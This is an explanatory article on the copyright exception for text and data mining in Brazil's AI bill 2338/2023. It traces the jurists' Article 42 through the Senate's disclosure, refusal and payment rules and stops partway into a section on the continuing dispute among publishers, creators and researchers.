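# The copyright exception for text and data mining in the Brazilian jurists' AI draft chaired by Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva

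## Why the jurists' draft dealt with copyright

Text and data mining is the computer analysis of large amounts of text or other data to find patterns and correlations. Scientists use it to survey more papers than anyone could read, and developers use it to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The computer usually has to copy the material first, which can infringe copyright. Japan, Singapore and the European Union have therefore adopted copyright exceptions for mining, which let people use protected works without the copyright owner's permission.

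Brazil has no copyright exception for text and data mining. In December 2022, a commission of jurists chaired by Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, gave the Senate a draft AI law with the first detailed proposal for one. Article 42 would have let research bodies, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries mine protected works without permission or payment, and let others do so under further conditions. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the draft as Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023. The Senate narrowed the exception before passing the bill in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, is still examining the bill.

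### Why mining can infringe copyright

Copyright protects the expression in a work but leaves its facts and ideas free to use. Allan Rocha de Souza, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro who argued for a mining exception throughout 2022, illustrated the difference with a Van Gogh painting. The painting is a work, he wrote in the news outlet Congresso em Foco, but its dimensions, colours and colour contrast are data about the work, which copyright does not protect.

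Before a program can compare a hundred thousand articles, somebody has to collect them, copy them, convert them into a machine-readable format and store them together. Brazil's copyright law of 1998 (Law 9,610) reserves much of this to the rights holder. The Brazilian Copyright Institute (IBDAutoral), a researchers' association of which Souza is scientific director, set out the problem for the jurists in *Inteligência Artificial, Direitos Autorais e Mineração de Textos e Dados* (2022). Article 8 of the law leaves ideas free, even for commercial use, but Article 29 gives the rights holder control over reproducing a work, adapting it and including it in a database. Miners may therefore infringe copyright as soon as they copy the works, even if nothing protected appears in the result.

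Article 7 also protects a database, but only if the selection, organisation or arrangement of its contents is original. This protection does not cover the data themselves. Article 87 lets the owner of a protected database forbid others to copy all or part of it, or to disclose the results of adapting it. A researcher may therefore need permission from both the owner of the database and the owners of the works in it.

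### What Brazilian law allowed

Articles 46 to 48 of the 1998 law list the exceptions. They cover such things as copying short excerpts and depicting works that stand permanently in public places. None of them names research or mining, as Souza and Schirru (2023), in *TDM and Brazilian Copyright*, point out. (Luca Schirru is the institute's executive director.)

Judges have read the list broadly. In 2011 the Superior Court of Justice decided a case between the archdiocese of Vitória and ECAD, the office that collects music royalties. It held that the listed exceptions are only examples, so a court may recognise a free use that the law does not mention. In 2019 the Federal Justice Council also told courts, in its Statement 115, to interpret Articles 46 to 48 "extensively", in line with fundamental rights and the social function of property, the constitutional principle that ownership must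 also serve society.

The court drew the limits of this freedom from that principle and from the three-step test, which appears in the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, and in TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property. Under the test, an exception must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the author or rights holder. Any new exception that Congress adds to Brazilian law must also meet the test.

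Someone who mines texts in Brazil could therefore argue in court that mining passes all three steps, and perhaps win, but it is hard to plan a research project on that basis. IBDAutoral told the jurists that, even with the broad reading, developers and researchers had to choose between doing without training material, signing very unequal contracts with rights holders, and working outside the law. Souza said that anyone who mined texts in Brazil was "at the limit of legality", to say the least. In *Data Mining and the Training of Artificial Intelligence Models in Brazil*, Blasi, Braga and Sampaio (2025), lawyers from outside the institute, still found neither a specific provision on AI training nor a clear legal interpretation.

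### The first attempt: Bill 21/2020

The federal government's AI strategy of April 2021 briefly mentioned the need for a mining exception. Bill 21/2020, which the Chamber passed on 29 September that year, tried to create one through a single item, "availability of data", in its list of principles for AI. Under that item, using data, databases and texts to train AI systems would not violate the copyright in them, provided the use did not affect the owner's normal exploitation of the work.

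Souza and Schirru welcomed this as the first legislative text to state the need for an exception, and found it short on precision and clarity. The institute's submission had gone through the faults one by one:

- The item mentioned texts but not "works", the central object of copyright law, and so might have left out images and sound, or had no effect at all.
- It permitted "use" without saying whether that meant collecting, copying, storing, adapting or sharing.
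- It covered training only, although an AI system also needs fresh data while it runs and when its developers update it.

The item also used only one part of the three-step test, normal exploitation, and did not mention the author's other legitimate interests. It was a principle in an AI law, which left courts to work out how it fitted with Articles 46 to 48.

IBDAutoral proposed redrafting the principle and adding an exception to Article 46 of the copyright law itself. The exception would have allowed mining for research and innovation, commercial or not, as long as the final aim was not simply to reproduce, display or disseminate the original work.

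### The jurists' commission

When Bill 21/2020 reached the Senate, it joined two other AI bills, 5,051/2019 and 872/2021. Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up the commission on 17 February 2022 to draft a text that could replace all three (Senado Federal, 2022). Cueva chaired the eighteen-member commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, was rapporteur, responsible for writing the report and proposing the text. Other members included Danilo Doneda, a pioneer of data-protection law in Brazil, and Mariana Valente, who had co-written a 2021 book chapter on data mining with Miguel Alvarenga, a signatory of the institute's submission. The commission had 120 days to finish its work, and in July it got another 120.

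It began with four days of public hearings in April and May. Copyright came up on 29 April in the fourth of twelve panels, which also covered sustainable development, competition, marketing and research. Fabrício da Mota Alves presided, and Valente and Victor Marcel Pinheiro moderated. Souza's fellow speakers came from an online marketplace, a technology manufacturers' association, a services-sector institute and a hospital. Nobody on the panel represented authors, publishers, record companies or the press, and judging by the list of speakers that Cueva gave in Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), nobody on the other eleven did either.

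So Souza was largely alone in addressing the subject. The transcript, Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), contains his full argument. He argued that modern research cannot do without mining because there are too many papers for any scientist to read; one preprint server had received about 21,000 on Covid-19 in less than a year. Without an exception, he said, nearly all advanced research in Brazil risked being illegal.

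He also told the jurists that the treaties posed no obstacle, since Japan, Singapore and the European Union would otherwise not have legislated as they had. Their laws are fair evidence that governments consider some mining exception compatible with the three-step test, but the rules differ, so they do not show that any particular wording would pass. The European Union's broader exception, which covers commercial mining, lets rights holders opt out by expressly reserving their rights. Souza did not mention this opt-out at the hearing, though IBDAutoral included it in June. His other comparison, that countries with an exception also score high on innovation, is weaker still, because he dated these exceptions to the previous few years and most of the countries he named were research powers long before that.

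Souza assured artists and authors that they would not be "minimally affected" and that only the owners of large original databases might be. The 1998 law does not support this, because Article 29 gives control over copying to whoever holds the rights in each text, picture or recording. The institute made the same point in its own submission two months later. Souza argued more convincingly on economic grounds that mining does not compete with a book or film because it does not put the work before the public. That is true of two of his examples, an epidemiological survey and a study of social-media trends. It is less obvious for a system that learns from songs or novels to produce new ones, which he did not discuss.

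Two members of the commission pressed him. Valente asked whether an AI law should include a rule on mining at that point. Estela Aranha, who said the subject was completely new to her, supported access to data for research and for small and medium-sized firms. But she worried that the few large companies with most of the computing power could extract the most from other people's material, causing financial harm even if the copyright owner's economic right remained intact. She asked how the law could limit their access. She also raised the environmental impact of cryptocurrency mining, which is unrelated to text and data mining, and the institute's submission distinguished the two.

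Copyright industries made their case in the written consultation, which drew 102 contributions, and not in the hearings. Souza and Schirru summarise what contributors told the commission about text and data mining. Research institutions and civil society organisations mostly wanted an exception, especially for research and innovation. Technology companies also wanted one, for legal clarity. The traditional copyright industries objected that an exception would cost them and authors money and would breach the three-step test. Some government bodies thought the matter belonged in intellectual property law, not the AI bill, and preferred a statement of principle to a detailed rule. Souza and Schirru, who took part on one side of the argument, write that the industries offered no evidence of harm, though a publisher would probably describe its submission differently.

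### From the hearings to Article 42

On 18 May the commission divided the drafting among five subgroups, including one on measures to encourage innovation. Valente coordinated one of the subgroups. The draft placed the text and data mining exception among the innovation measures, alongside regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under an authority's supervision.

The commission wrote in Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) that data should be a common good and should circulate for training machines and developing AI, without harming copyright owners. The commission meant Article 42 to encourage innovation, scientific research and research in the public interest, to remove legal uncertainty, and to put Brazilian and foreign developers on an equal footing. The last aim echoes the institute's warning that Brazil would otherwise remain only a consumer of other countries'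 technology.

IBDAutoral also influenced the draft's wording. Article 42 excludes mining whose aim is simply to reproduce, display or disseminate the original work, a limit the institute had proposed, and the draft's definition of mining closely follows the institute's. But the jurists did not accept the whole proposal. The institute wanted one rule for everybody, written into the copyright law. The jurists made mining easier for named kinds of institution and kept the exception in the AI law, although some government bodies had advised putting it elsewhere.

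The commission approved its report on 1 December 2022. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), Mendes mentioned mining once, in passing, in her presentation, and no member discussed Article 42 before the vote. She said afterwards that the members had reached the text unanimously and that the report was a collective work, not hers. The members had held their debates in internal meetings, so the unanimity shows that nobody opposed the draft as a whole but is little evidence of how strongly each member supported the copyright exception. Doneda died in the following days, and on 6 December the commission handed Pacheco a report of more than 900 pages.

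Cueva spoke about the draft in general terms. On 1 December he said that it reflected "perhaps an average opinion of all the members". On the day of delivery, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), he said he hoped that the commission had erred neither by doing too much nor by doing too little. In his prepared speech he described the text as a balance that "regulates without stifling". In these remarks he mentioned mining and copyright only when he read out the title of the April panel, and he gave no opinion on either. Article 42 was the position of the commission he chaired, and his statements there give no reason to attribute it to him personally.

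## What Article 42 allowed and on what conditions

Article 42 opened with a general permission for research bodies, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries, subject to four conditions. The three paragraphs that followed covered the storage of copies, mining for "other analytical activities" and personal data. Article 4 defined mining.

Pacheco's bill kept both articles. *Bill of Law No. 2.338/23*, an English translation by the law firm Campos Thomaz Advogados, omits the statement that opens Article 42 in the Portuguese original, which says that the automated use of works for mining does not infringe copyright. As a result, the translated article sets conditions but permits nothing.

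### What counted as mining

Article 4 defined text and data mining in the usual way, as analysing large amounts of data or text for patterns and correlations, but required the patterns to yield information relevant to developing or using AI systems. By including use as well as development, the jurists fixed one fault of Bill 21/2020, which covered only training.

The link to AI also made the definition narrower than the one in the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, which covers any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to produce information, whether or not it uses AI. Article 42 might have covered a Brazilian historian who analysed old novels with a machine-learning program but not a colleague who counted words in the same novels with a simple script. That distinction seems hard to justify, since both historians copy the same books.

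The definition mentions text but not pictures, music or film. These could count as "data", and Article 42 applied to "works" of every kind, so a court would probably have included them. Sound recordings are less certain, because a recording is not itself a work and the record company's right in it is a related right. But the jurists wrote that mining does not infringe *direitos autorais*, which the 1998 law uses for both copyright and related rights.

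Article 42 permitted acts such as "extraction, reproduction, storage and transformation", which cover the usual steps in mining. The words "such as" left the list open, so a court could have added a step that the jurists had not foreseen. Souza and Schirru singled out this wording as friendly to innovation. The EU's mining exceptions cover fewer acts, mainly reproduction and extraction.

### Who could mine, and on what conditions

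The named bodies could mine for any of their activities, not only for research. A museum, for example, could have mined to catalogue a collection. Souza and Schirru praised this too. The jurists neither defined these bodies nor required them to be non-profit, so a drug company's laboratory could have claimed to be a research organisation. A freelance reporter, who is neither an organisation nor an institution, would have had to rely on paragraph 2. A later version of the bill left out news organisations, and Schirru queried their absence in *Audiência Pública*.

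The named bodies had to meet four conditions:

- The aim was not simply to reproduce, display or disseminate the original work.
- They used the works only as far as their purpose required.
- The use did not unjustifiably harm the rights holders' economic interests.
- The use did not compete with the normal exploitation of the works.

Souza and Schirru complained that these conditions "seem to be cumulative", which made the article less flexible than it could have been. The jurists joined the conditions with "and", which supports this reading. A miner who met three and failed one would have lost the exception. In the United States, by contrast, judges deciding fair use weigh several factors together, and a strong factor can make up for a weak one. Still, the criticism matters less because the conditions on harm and competition come from the three-step test, which Brazilian courts apply to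 exceptions anyway.

The jurists changed the treaties' test slightly. The treaties protect the rights holder's "legitimate interests", whereas Article 42 mentioned only economic ones. A poet who lost no money but objected on principle to a machine being trained on her poems could not have relied on that condition.

The jurists also left "normal exploitation" undefined, although two research centres, IP.rec and CEPI/FGV, had stressed the need to define it in the written consultation, according to the Senado Federal's final report. The gap becomes serious once publishers sell licences for mining. If selling those licences is normal exploitation, any free mining competes with it, and the exception shrinks as the licence market grows. If it is not, publishers cannot charge the bodies the exception covers. A court would probably have hesitated to let a publisher cancel a university's exception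 by offering a licence, but it might have been less sympathetic to a company that could easily afford one.

Paragraph 1 addressed the fear that collections made for mining would turn into free libraries. Miners had to keep their copies under "strict security conditions", and only for as long as they needed them for the mining or to verify the results of scientific research. The jurists set no technical standard for the security conditions.

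Paragraph 3 applied Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018 to any mining that involved personal data. Article 42 made an exception only to copyright, so a hospital that mined case reports would still have had to comply with the rules on patients' data.

### Whether companies could rely on paragraph 2

Paragraph 2 extended the exception to mining "for other analytical activities in artificial intelligence systems". All four conditions and the storage rule still applied, along with two more conditions. The activities could not communicate the work to the public, and the miner had to obtain access to the work legitimately.

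The word "other" in paragraph 2 is ambiguous. The opening of Article 42 names certain bodies but does not limit them to certain activities, so it is unclear what the "other" activities are meant to differ from. The paragraph could mean only that universities, newspapers and the other named bodies may carry out further kinds of analysis, or that everyone else may mine text and data too, including companies. Souza and Schirru took the broader view in January 2023 and gave commercial organisations as their example.

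Their reading is better. The named bodies could already mine for all their activities, so under the narrow reading paragraph 2 would have almost no effect except to impose extra conditions on them. The commission also said in its final report for the Senado Federal that the article covered "other actors in specific situations". It did not identify those actors, but nothing in the text excludes companies.

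It is less clear whether a company could train a system that writes or draws. In the same explanation, the commission described mining as lawful so long as it was not for "expressive ends". Article 42 does not contain that phrase and excludes only mining that aims simply to reproduce, display or disseminate the original. A program that learns from novels to write new ones does more than reproduce them, but its purpose is plainly expressive. A novelist could have asked a court to read the article in light of the explanation, and a developer could have answered that the jurists had left that limit out of the article.

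The timing helps to explain the gap, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day before the commission approved its report. The draft defined an AI system as one that produces "predictions, recommendations or decisions". The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI law had also included "content" in a similar list. A chatbot can be made to fit the Brazilian definition, since it works by predicting the next piece of text, but most of the uses the draft classed as high-risk were of another kind, such as credit scoring, recruitment and medical diagnosis.

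According to the Senado Federal transcript of 6 December, Cueva said that the commission's report justified all the political and technical choices in the draft. The report, which the Senado Federal published in Supplement B to number 204 of its official journal, explains the copyright rules in only two passages on one page. There the commission mentioned the aims of innovation and legal certainty, the balance that contributors had asked for, and the requirements of the treaties. It did not explain what the "specific situations" were, or why only paragraph 2 required legitimate access.

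Souza and Schirru's other criticism was of the legitimate access requirement, which they described only as a matter for "further discussion". The draft did not define legitimate access. If a newspaper put an article on the open web but forbade mining in its terms of use, it is unclear whether a company that copied the article would have had legitimate access to it. The draft also did not expressly require the bodies it named to have legitimate access. On the wording alone, a university could have mined books from a pirate site, unless a court held that doing so unjustifiably harmed the publishers.

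Article 42 gave rights holders no payment and no opt-out, and it did not require miners to disclose which works they had used. The lack of disclosure weakened the four conditions, because authors who do not know that someone has mined their books cannot object to the harm. Article 8 of the draft let people affected by an AI decision ask what data was behind it and where the data came from, but it gave no such right to authors whose novels had helped to train the system.

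Despite these gaps, Souza and Schirru called the text "more precise, reasonable and functional" than Bill 21/2020, and thought the Senate would very likely pass a mining exception. They were not neutral, since their institute had proposed some of the wording, but they were clearly right that the text was more precise. The earlier bill had presented the exception as a mere principle, whereas the jurists presented it as a right. Mendes mentioned it only briefly on 1 December, but called it "a specific right" and one of the draft's two main measures to foster innovation, according to the Senado Federal transcript.

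### Comparison with the European Union and Japan

Article 3 of the EU's 2019 directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine for scientific research. Pereira's *Direitos Autorais & Machine Learning* explains that a research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research or have a public-interest mission. The exception overrides contract terms that forbid mining, and rights holders receive no compensation because the EU's legislators expected the harm to them to be minimal. Article 4 lets anyone mine for any purpose unless the rights holder has opted out.

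Japan has one broad rule, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019. Anyone may use a work as far as necessary if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it nor to let others enjoy them. Data analysis is one of the statute's examples. The rule does not apply where the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. *Inteligencia Artificial Generativa e os direitos autorais* (2025), from the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB, points out that the rule also does not cover training that specifically aims to reproduce creative expression.

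| Rule | Who may mine | Lawful access required? | Opt-out for rights holders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 42, main rule | Research and news organisations, museums, archives, libraries | Not expressly | No |
| Article 42, paragraph 2 | Others, on the broad reading | Yes | No |
| EU directive, Article 3 | Research and heritage institutions, for scientific research | Yes | No |
| EU directive, Article 4 | Anyone, for any purpose | Yes | Yes |
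| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone, if not to enjoy the work's expression | Not expressly | No |

Newspapers would have done better in Brazil than in the EU, where a newsroom normally has to use Article 4 and respect opt-outs. Universities would have had a wider choice of purposes but less protection against publishers' contracts, because Article 42 had no rule on contract terms. For companies, the broad reading of paragraph 2 comes close to the EU's Article 4 without the opt-out. But with an opt-out, a developer at least knows which works to avoid. Under Article 42, a Brazilian developer would have had to judge harm and competition for itself, and might have learned only in court that it was wrong. The commission's remark about "expressive ends" resembles the Japanese rule, but Japan put its limit in the statute.

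### Three invented cases

Suppose a university in Recife wants to trace how newspapers have covered dengue since 1980. It copies two million articles from publishers' digital archives, converts the scans into text and trains a program to sort them by theme. Article 42 would almost certainly have allowed this. The university is a research institution, all the steps are on the list, and charts of news coverage do not replace a newspaper archive. The archive may be an original database, but the 1998 law protects such databases as works, so the exception should cover them too. The university would have had to store the articles securely and delete them after verifying its results, so it could not have published the collection for other researchers. The main doubt is whether the publishers could have stopped the project through their subscription terms.

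Suppose a newspaper investigates whether judges give lighter sentences to defendants with political connections. It mines 300,000 court files and 500 political biographies for names that appear in both. It needs no copyright exception for the judgments, because Article 8 of the 1998 law leaves judicial decisions unprotected. Lawyers' pleadings and experts' reports may be protected, but the newspaper could have relied on Article 42 to mine them and the biographies, even if it is run for profit. It would have had good reason to copy whole books, since it cannot know in advance which pages contain the names. The files are full of personal data, but the data protection law largely exempts work done solely for journalism. Article 42 covered only the mining, so the newspaper would have needed the ordinary exception for quotation to print passages from the biographies.

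The answer would change if the newspaper downloaded pirated copies of the biographies. Article 42 did not expressly require it to obtain them legitimately, but the publishers could argue that the lost sales were an unjustified harm. If the newspaper later used the same copies to sell its subscribers detailed summaries, those summaries might well compete with the books.

Finally, suppose a company trains a commercial chatbot on 50,000 Brazilian novels. The company is not one of the named bodies, so it needs the broad reading of paragraph 2. It must then show that training is an "analytical activity". This is arguable, because training consists of finding statistical patterns in text, but the customers are paying for the writing, not the analysis. If the company took the novels from a pirate site, it does not meet the access condition. If it bought them, it must still make sure the chatbot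 does not give users long passages, because that could amount to communicating the novels to the public.

The hardest question is competition. The chatbot might produce detective stories that take readers from living novelists without replacing any particular book. The company could argue that Article 42 protected the exploitation of "the works", meaning the novels it had copied, and that copyright has never stopped rivals from writing in the same genre. The novelists could point to the separate condition on economic interests, which is not limited to sales of a particular book, and to the commission's remark about expressive ends. A company that had bought its copies and prevented the chatbot from repeating them would have had a serious defence, but building a business on it would have been risky.

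## How the Senate replaced it with disclosure, refusal and payment

The Senate kept an exception for mining but took newspapers and companies out of it. It also gave rights holders information about the works used to build AI systems, a right to refuse, and payment, none of which the jurists had given them. Senator Eduardo Gomes drafted these rules as rapporteur of the temporary committee that the Senate created in August 2023 to examine the bill.

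### Gomes's versions of the text

Gomes produced a preliminary text in April 2024, but the official record of the bill's progress, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), does not list it. For the committee's meeting of 24 April, the record lists only two documents, both from outside bodies. The report Gomes filed on 7 June, *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024), put the exception in Article 60 and the right to refuse in Article 61, but its payment rule still referred to them as Articles 53 and 54. Those numbers must have come from an earlier draft, probably April's, that contained all three rules.

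The June exception was much narrower than Article 42. Gomes added educational institutions to the list, but every organization on it now needed lawful access to the works and could not mine for commercial purposes. He excluded institutions affiliated with or controlled by a for-profit AI supplier. He also dropped paragraph 2, which had arguably let companies mine.

Outside the exception, rights holders could forbid developers to use their works. A company that punished them for refusing, for example by ranking a newspaper lower in its search results, would break competition law. Developers would have to state which protected works they had used in training. Gomes was more tentative about payment, which he left to a regulatory sandbox where an authority would work out what the makers of commercial systems owed.

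Gomes's second report, also called *Parecer* (2024), followed on 18 June and changed little of this. It kept the disclosure duty for developers but removed it for deployers, the organisations that put a system to use. Gomes revised the text again on 4 July, 28 November, 3 December and 5 December. By the end of November, the rule against punishing refusal no longer had its own article, and the payment experiment had become an obligation to pay.

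Accounts differ on when news organisations were removed from the list of exempt bodies. Both June reports include them, but the bill that the Senate passed does not. The full Senate changed only the wording of Article 44, so Gomes must have removed them in committee, after 18 June and no later than 5 December. He did not mention the change when he presented the final version.

### The amendments and the votes

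On 2 December several senators filed amendments to the copyright section. Mecias de Jesus's *Emenda* proposed the widest exception. Any developer could use works it had lawfully accessed, provided its main aim was not to reproduce them. Developers could share copies only to check results or for joint research. Rights holders could opt out in machine-readable form, except from scientific research, and developers would owe them nothing.

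Jesus argued that developers cannot identify every work in a huge training set. He also warned that compulsory payment might lead them to leave out Brazilian Portuguese, because of the cost and because Brazil has no complete public register of rights holders. Both difficulties are real, but developers had to respect his opt-out only where no other exception applied, and another article of the same amendment gave them a general exception. A company could therefore have argued that the opt-out never bound it.

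Marcos Rogério did not object to the substance of the rules, but he wanted to take copyright out of the AI bill and deal with it in an urgent, parallel change to the 1998 copyright law. He told the committee that courts would otherwise have to choose between the newer AI law and the specialised copyright law. He said he fully supported protecting creators, and he did not press his amendment.

The transcript of the vote, Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), records Gomes's decisions on the twelve copyright amendments from that final round. He accepted one in full, Efraim Filho's change to Article 62, accepted seven in part, including Rogério's, and rejected four, including Jesus's wider exception. He said he wanted to balance the sectors affected without unduly restricting copyright. Humberto Costa defended the section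 by comparing creative work to the iron that a metal industry has to buy. The comparison is imperfect, because training does not use up a song, but it explains why he thought developers should pay.

The committee approved the text on 5 December without a counted vote. Jesus then proposed a smaller change in the full Senate. *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)* (Jesus, 2024) would have let rights holders refuse easily, for each work individually and by automated means. This would have helped authors, and he argued that it would cost AI companies nothing. Gomes rejected it, along with every other plenary amendment that its sponsor had not withdrawn.

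The Senate passed the bill on 10 December. Senators Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta recorded their opposition. The parties had withdrawn all their requests for separate votes, so the result is weak evidence of what senators thought about the copyright section.

### What Articles 62 to 66 require

Article 62 obliges a developer that uses protected content to publish a summary of it, subject to trade secrets. According to the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros' *Indicação nº 76/2026* (2026), the section covers mining, retraining, testing, validation and application as well as training. The June rule required developers to state which works they had used, but a summary can be much vaguer. A company might write "Brazilian fiction, 1950 to 2020" and claim that the titles are a trade secret. The Senate left the level of detail to later regulation.

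Authors may have another way to get the information. A speaker's slides from a September 2025 hearing, published by the Câmara dos Deputados, cite Article 30 of the 1998 law, which requires anyone who reproduces a work to keep records that let the author monitor its economic use. If a court applied that rule to training copies, a novelist could ask for more than the published summary. But the rule refers to the number of copies, and fits a print run better than a training set.

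Article 63 contains what remains of the jurists' exception. It covers scientific, research and educational organisations, museums, public archives and libraries, provided they have lawful access and no commercial purpose. It keeps Article 42's conditions on necessity, harm and competition, and the June exclusion of bodies tied to AI companies.

The access condition closes Article 42's gap on pirated copies. The ban on commercial purposes is harder to apply, because Article 63 does not specify whether the purpose is judged at the time of copying or later. Suppose a university hospital trains a diagnostic program for its own research and licenses it to a company three years later. The hospital could argue that its purpose was scientific when it copied the articles, while a publisher could cite the licence fees as evidence of a commercial purpose.

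Article 64 lets rights holders forbid the use of their content in developing AI, except where Article 63 applies. It is unclear what happens if they stay silent. If they only "may forbid" a use, a developer can argue that it may proceed until they do, as with an opt-out. But Article 29 of the copyright law requires the author's prior and express authorisation for reproduction, and Article 64 does not repeal it. Rogério had predicted this kind of conflict.

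Rights holders have the better argument, since the Senate presented the section as protection for them and an opt-out would give them less control than they have now. But if developers already need permission, the right to forbid use adds very little. A court might try to give that right a purpose by reading Articles 64 and 65 together as a licence to use works for payment until the owner objects. The Senate should have chosen between these readings, because they determine whether a company must contact 50,000 novelists before training or only has to stop when one of them complains.

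Article 65 requires any "AI agent", the bill's term for developers, distributors and deployers, to pay rights holders when it uses protected content to mine, train or develop a system. Rights holders may negotiate directly or through collective associations, and may license their works for free. The payment must be reasonable and proportionate, and must reflect factors such as the company's size and how much the system's output competes with the original works.

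Rights holders qualify for payment if they live in Brazil, whatever their nationality, or if they live in a country that gives Brazilians equivalent protection. The bill forbids other rights holders to charge.

Article 66 requires AI systems that use images, voices or recordings identifying a person to respect personality rights, which the Civil Code already protects. A dubbing actor whose voice a company clones could rely on the article as well as the existing Code. Article 66 does not regulate contracts in which performers sign these rights away. In September 2025 the Culture Ministry's copyright secretary suggested banning such transfers, limiting the length of licences and requiring a new payment for each use of a digital replica, according to slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados.

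Breaches of the copyright rules carry the AI law's general penalties. In June Gomes had set a maximum fine of R$50 million per infringement, or 2% of the group's gross revenue in Brazil, and the Senate kept that ceiling. His June text also let the authority suspend a system or ban the use of particular databases, which could hurt a developer more than a fine. These penalties did not replace compensation for the rights holder. The June text delayed the copyright rules until 730 days after publication. The Senate kept 730 days as the general period but set earlier dates for some parts of the law.

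### The three cases under the new rules

The Recife university that mines newspaper articles about dengue keeps its exception because its subscriptions give it lawful access and it sells nothing. But training a program makes it a developer, so it would probably have to publish a summary of the articles. It would also have to choose partners carefully, since a research institute controlled by an AI company could not rely on Article 63 for the same project.

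Article 1 of the bill complicates this case because it excludes certain research and development from the law. Gomes described the exclusion as broad when he presented the final text. A university whose research is excluded would not have to publish anything, but a publisher could then argue that the university had also lost the exception, since Article 63 is part of the same law. The Senate is very unlikely to have intended that result, and a court would probably avoid it.

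The newspaper that investigates judges is worse off. It may still mine the judgments, but it has no exception for the 500 biographies or for protected documents in the court files. If it trains a system on them, it must publish a summary, respect refusals and pay. If it only searches for names with a simple script, it is not developing AI, and Articles 62 to 65 probably do not apply. The 1998 law would then apply, and the newspaper would have to argue in court that the exceptions listed there are only examples. That argument would be weaker than it is today, because the publishers could reply that Congress had considered an exception for journalism and removed it.

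A partnership with a university might not help either. The university could run the analysis, but a publisher could object that the purpose was to sell newspapers.

The chatbot company loses the defence that paragraph 2 of Article 42 might have given it. It must disclose its use of the 50,000 novels, respect refusals and pay, even if it bought every copy. In return, it gains some certainty because it no longer has to persuade a judge that training is an "analytical activity" or that its detective stories do not compete with the novels. A company with money might prefer the Senate's rules to the jurists' if courts treat Article 64 as an opt-out, but it would be much worse off if they require permission first.

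| Case | Under Article 42 | Under Articles 62 to 66 |
|---|---|---|
| University studying dengue coverage | Almost certainly free to mine | Still free to mine; probably has to publish a summary |
| Newspaper investigating judges | Free to mine if it met the four conditions | No exception; payment if it develops AI with protected works |
| Company training a chatbot on novels | Uncertain defence under paragraph 2; no payment | Disclosure, refusals and payment; unclear if it needs permission first |

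### What the Senate left unfinished

Article 65 lists factors to consider but does not set a rate or specify what the rate should apply to. Suppose the chatbot company earns R$200 million a year. At R$10 per novel it would owe R$500,000. At 1% of revenue it would owe R$2 million, or R$40 per novel. Both sums could be reasonable and proportionate. Article 65 also does not specify whether the company pays once or every year, or who decides if the two sides cannot agree. A collective association could set a price for its members, but a novelist who negotiates alone has little leverage except her right to refuse.

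Even with a tariff, somebody would have to work out whose novels the company used. Training adjusts numbers in the model, and there is no settled way to tell from those numbers which books shaped them or how much each one mattered. The practical evidence is the developer's own record of what it copied, and the public may see only a summary of it. In the same slides for the Câmara dos Deputados, the copyright secretary proposed supporting a repository of rights holders and their opt-outs, and making distributors responsible for the disclosure duty if the developer does not meet it. Both ideas would help, especially with a foreign developer that has no office in Brazil, but a repository would show only who owns a novel, not whether a company had trained on it.

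Refusal has a similar problem, because if a novelist forbids the use of her books after training, the company can delete its copies but the model keeps what it learned from them. Under Article 64, a ban at that stage does not free the company from paying damages, but the article does not require it to withdraw the model or retrain it without her books. Her refusal should at least bind the company the next time it retrains the model, since the section covers retraining. She would still have to tell each developer separately, because the Senate created no common way to refuse. Jesus's rejected amendment would have made this easier. The articles also leave open whether companies owe anything for models they trained before the law takes effect.

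The rule on foreign rights holders could work against Brazilian authors. Japan lets companies train on books without paying, so a novelist in Tokyo would probably receive nothing under Article 65, while one in Salvador would have to be paid. This gives developers a financial reason to use fewer Brazilian books, which is close to what Jesus feared. The rule may also conflict with the Berne Convention, which generally requires member countries to give foreign authors the same rights as their own. Brazil could answer that payment for AI training is a new right outside that obligation, but a foreign publisher would have a good case for challenging the rule.

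Companies might avoid the payment more simply by training in another country. Copying done abroad normally falls under that country's copyright law, and Articles 62 to 66 do not clearly extend the duty to pay to models trained abroad and sold in Brazil. Sérgio Branco, a law professor, raised this problem in slides for the Câmara dos Deputados in September 2025, listing the likely results as training in another territory, no payment of copyright, and no competitive Brazilian models. His prediction depends on how much the payment costs compared with computing power, staff and access to Brazilian customers. But a large foreign company can move its training far more easily than a small Brazilian firm can, so without a rule for imported models, the duty to pay could fall mainly on Brazilian developers.

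## The dispute among creators, publishers, technology firms and researchers

Almost every group affected by the Senate's version has asked the Chamber to change it. Book publishers want to delete what is left of the text and data mining exception, while researchers want to widen it. Musicians, actors and the government defend the duty to pay for training, but critics of that duty expect companies to avoid it by training abroad.

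### Whether any exception should survive

SNEL, the national union of book publishers, wants the Chamber to delete Article 63. Its president, Dante Cid, argued in *Audiência Pública Projeto de Lei 2338/2023* that the article breaches the three-step test. He was also speaking for two other book-trade bodies, according to the International Publishers Association. Dalton Morato of ABDR, an association that fights unlicensed copying of books, made the same argument in almost the same words in his own *Audiência Pública Projeto de Lei 2338/2023* (2025).

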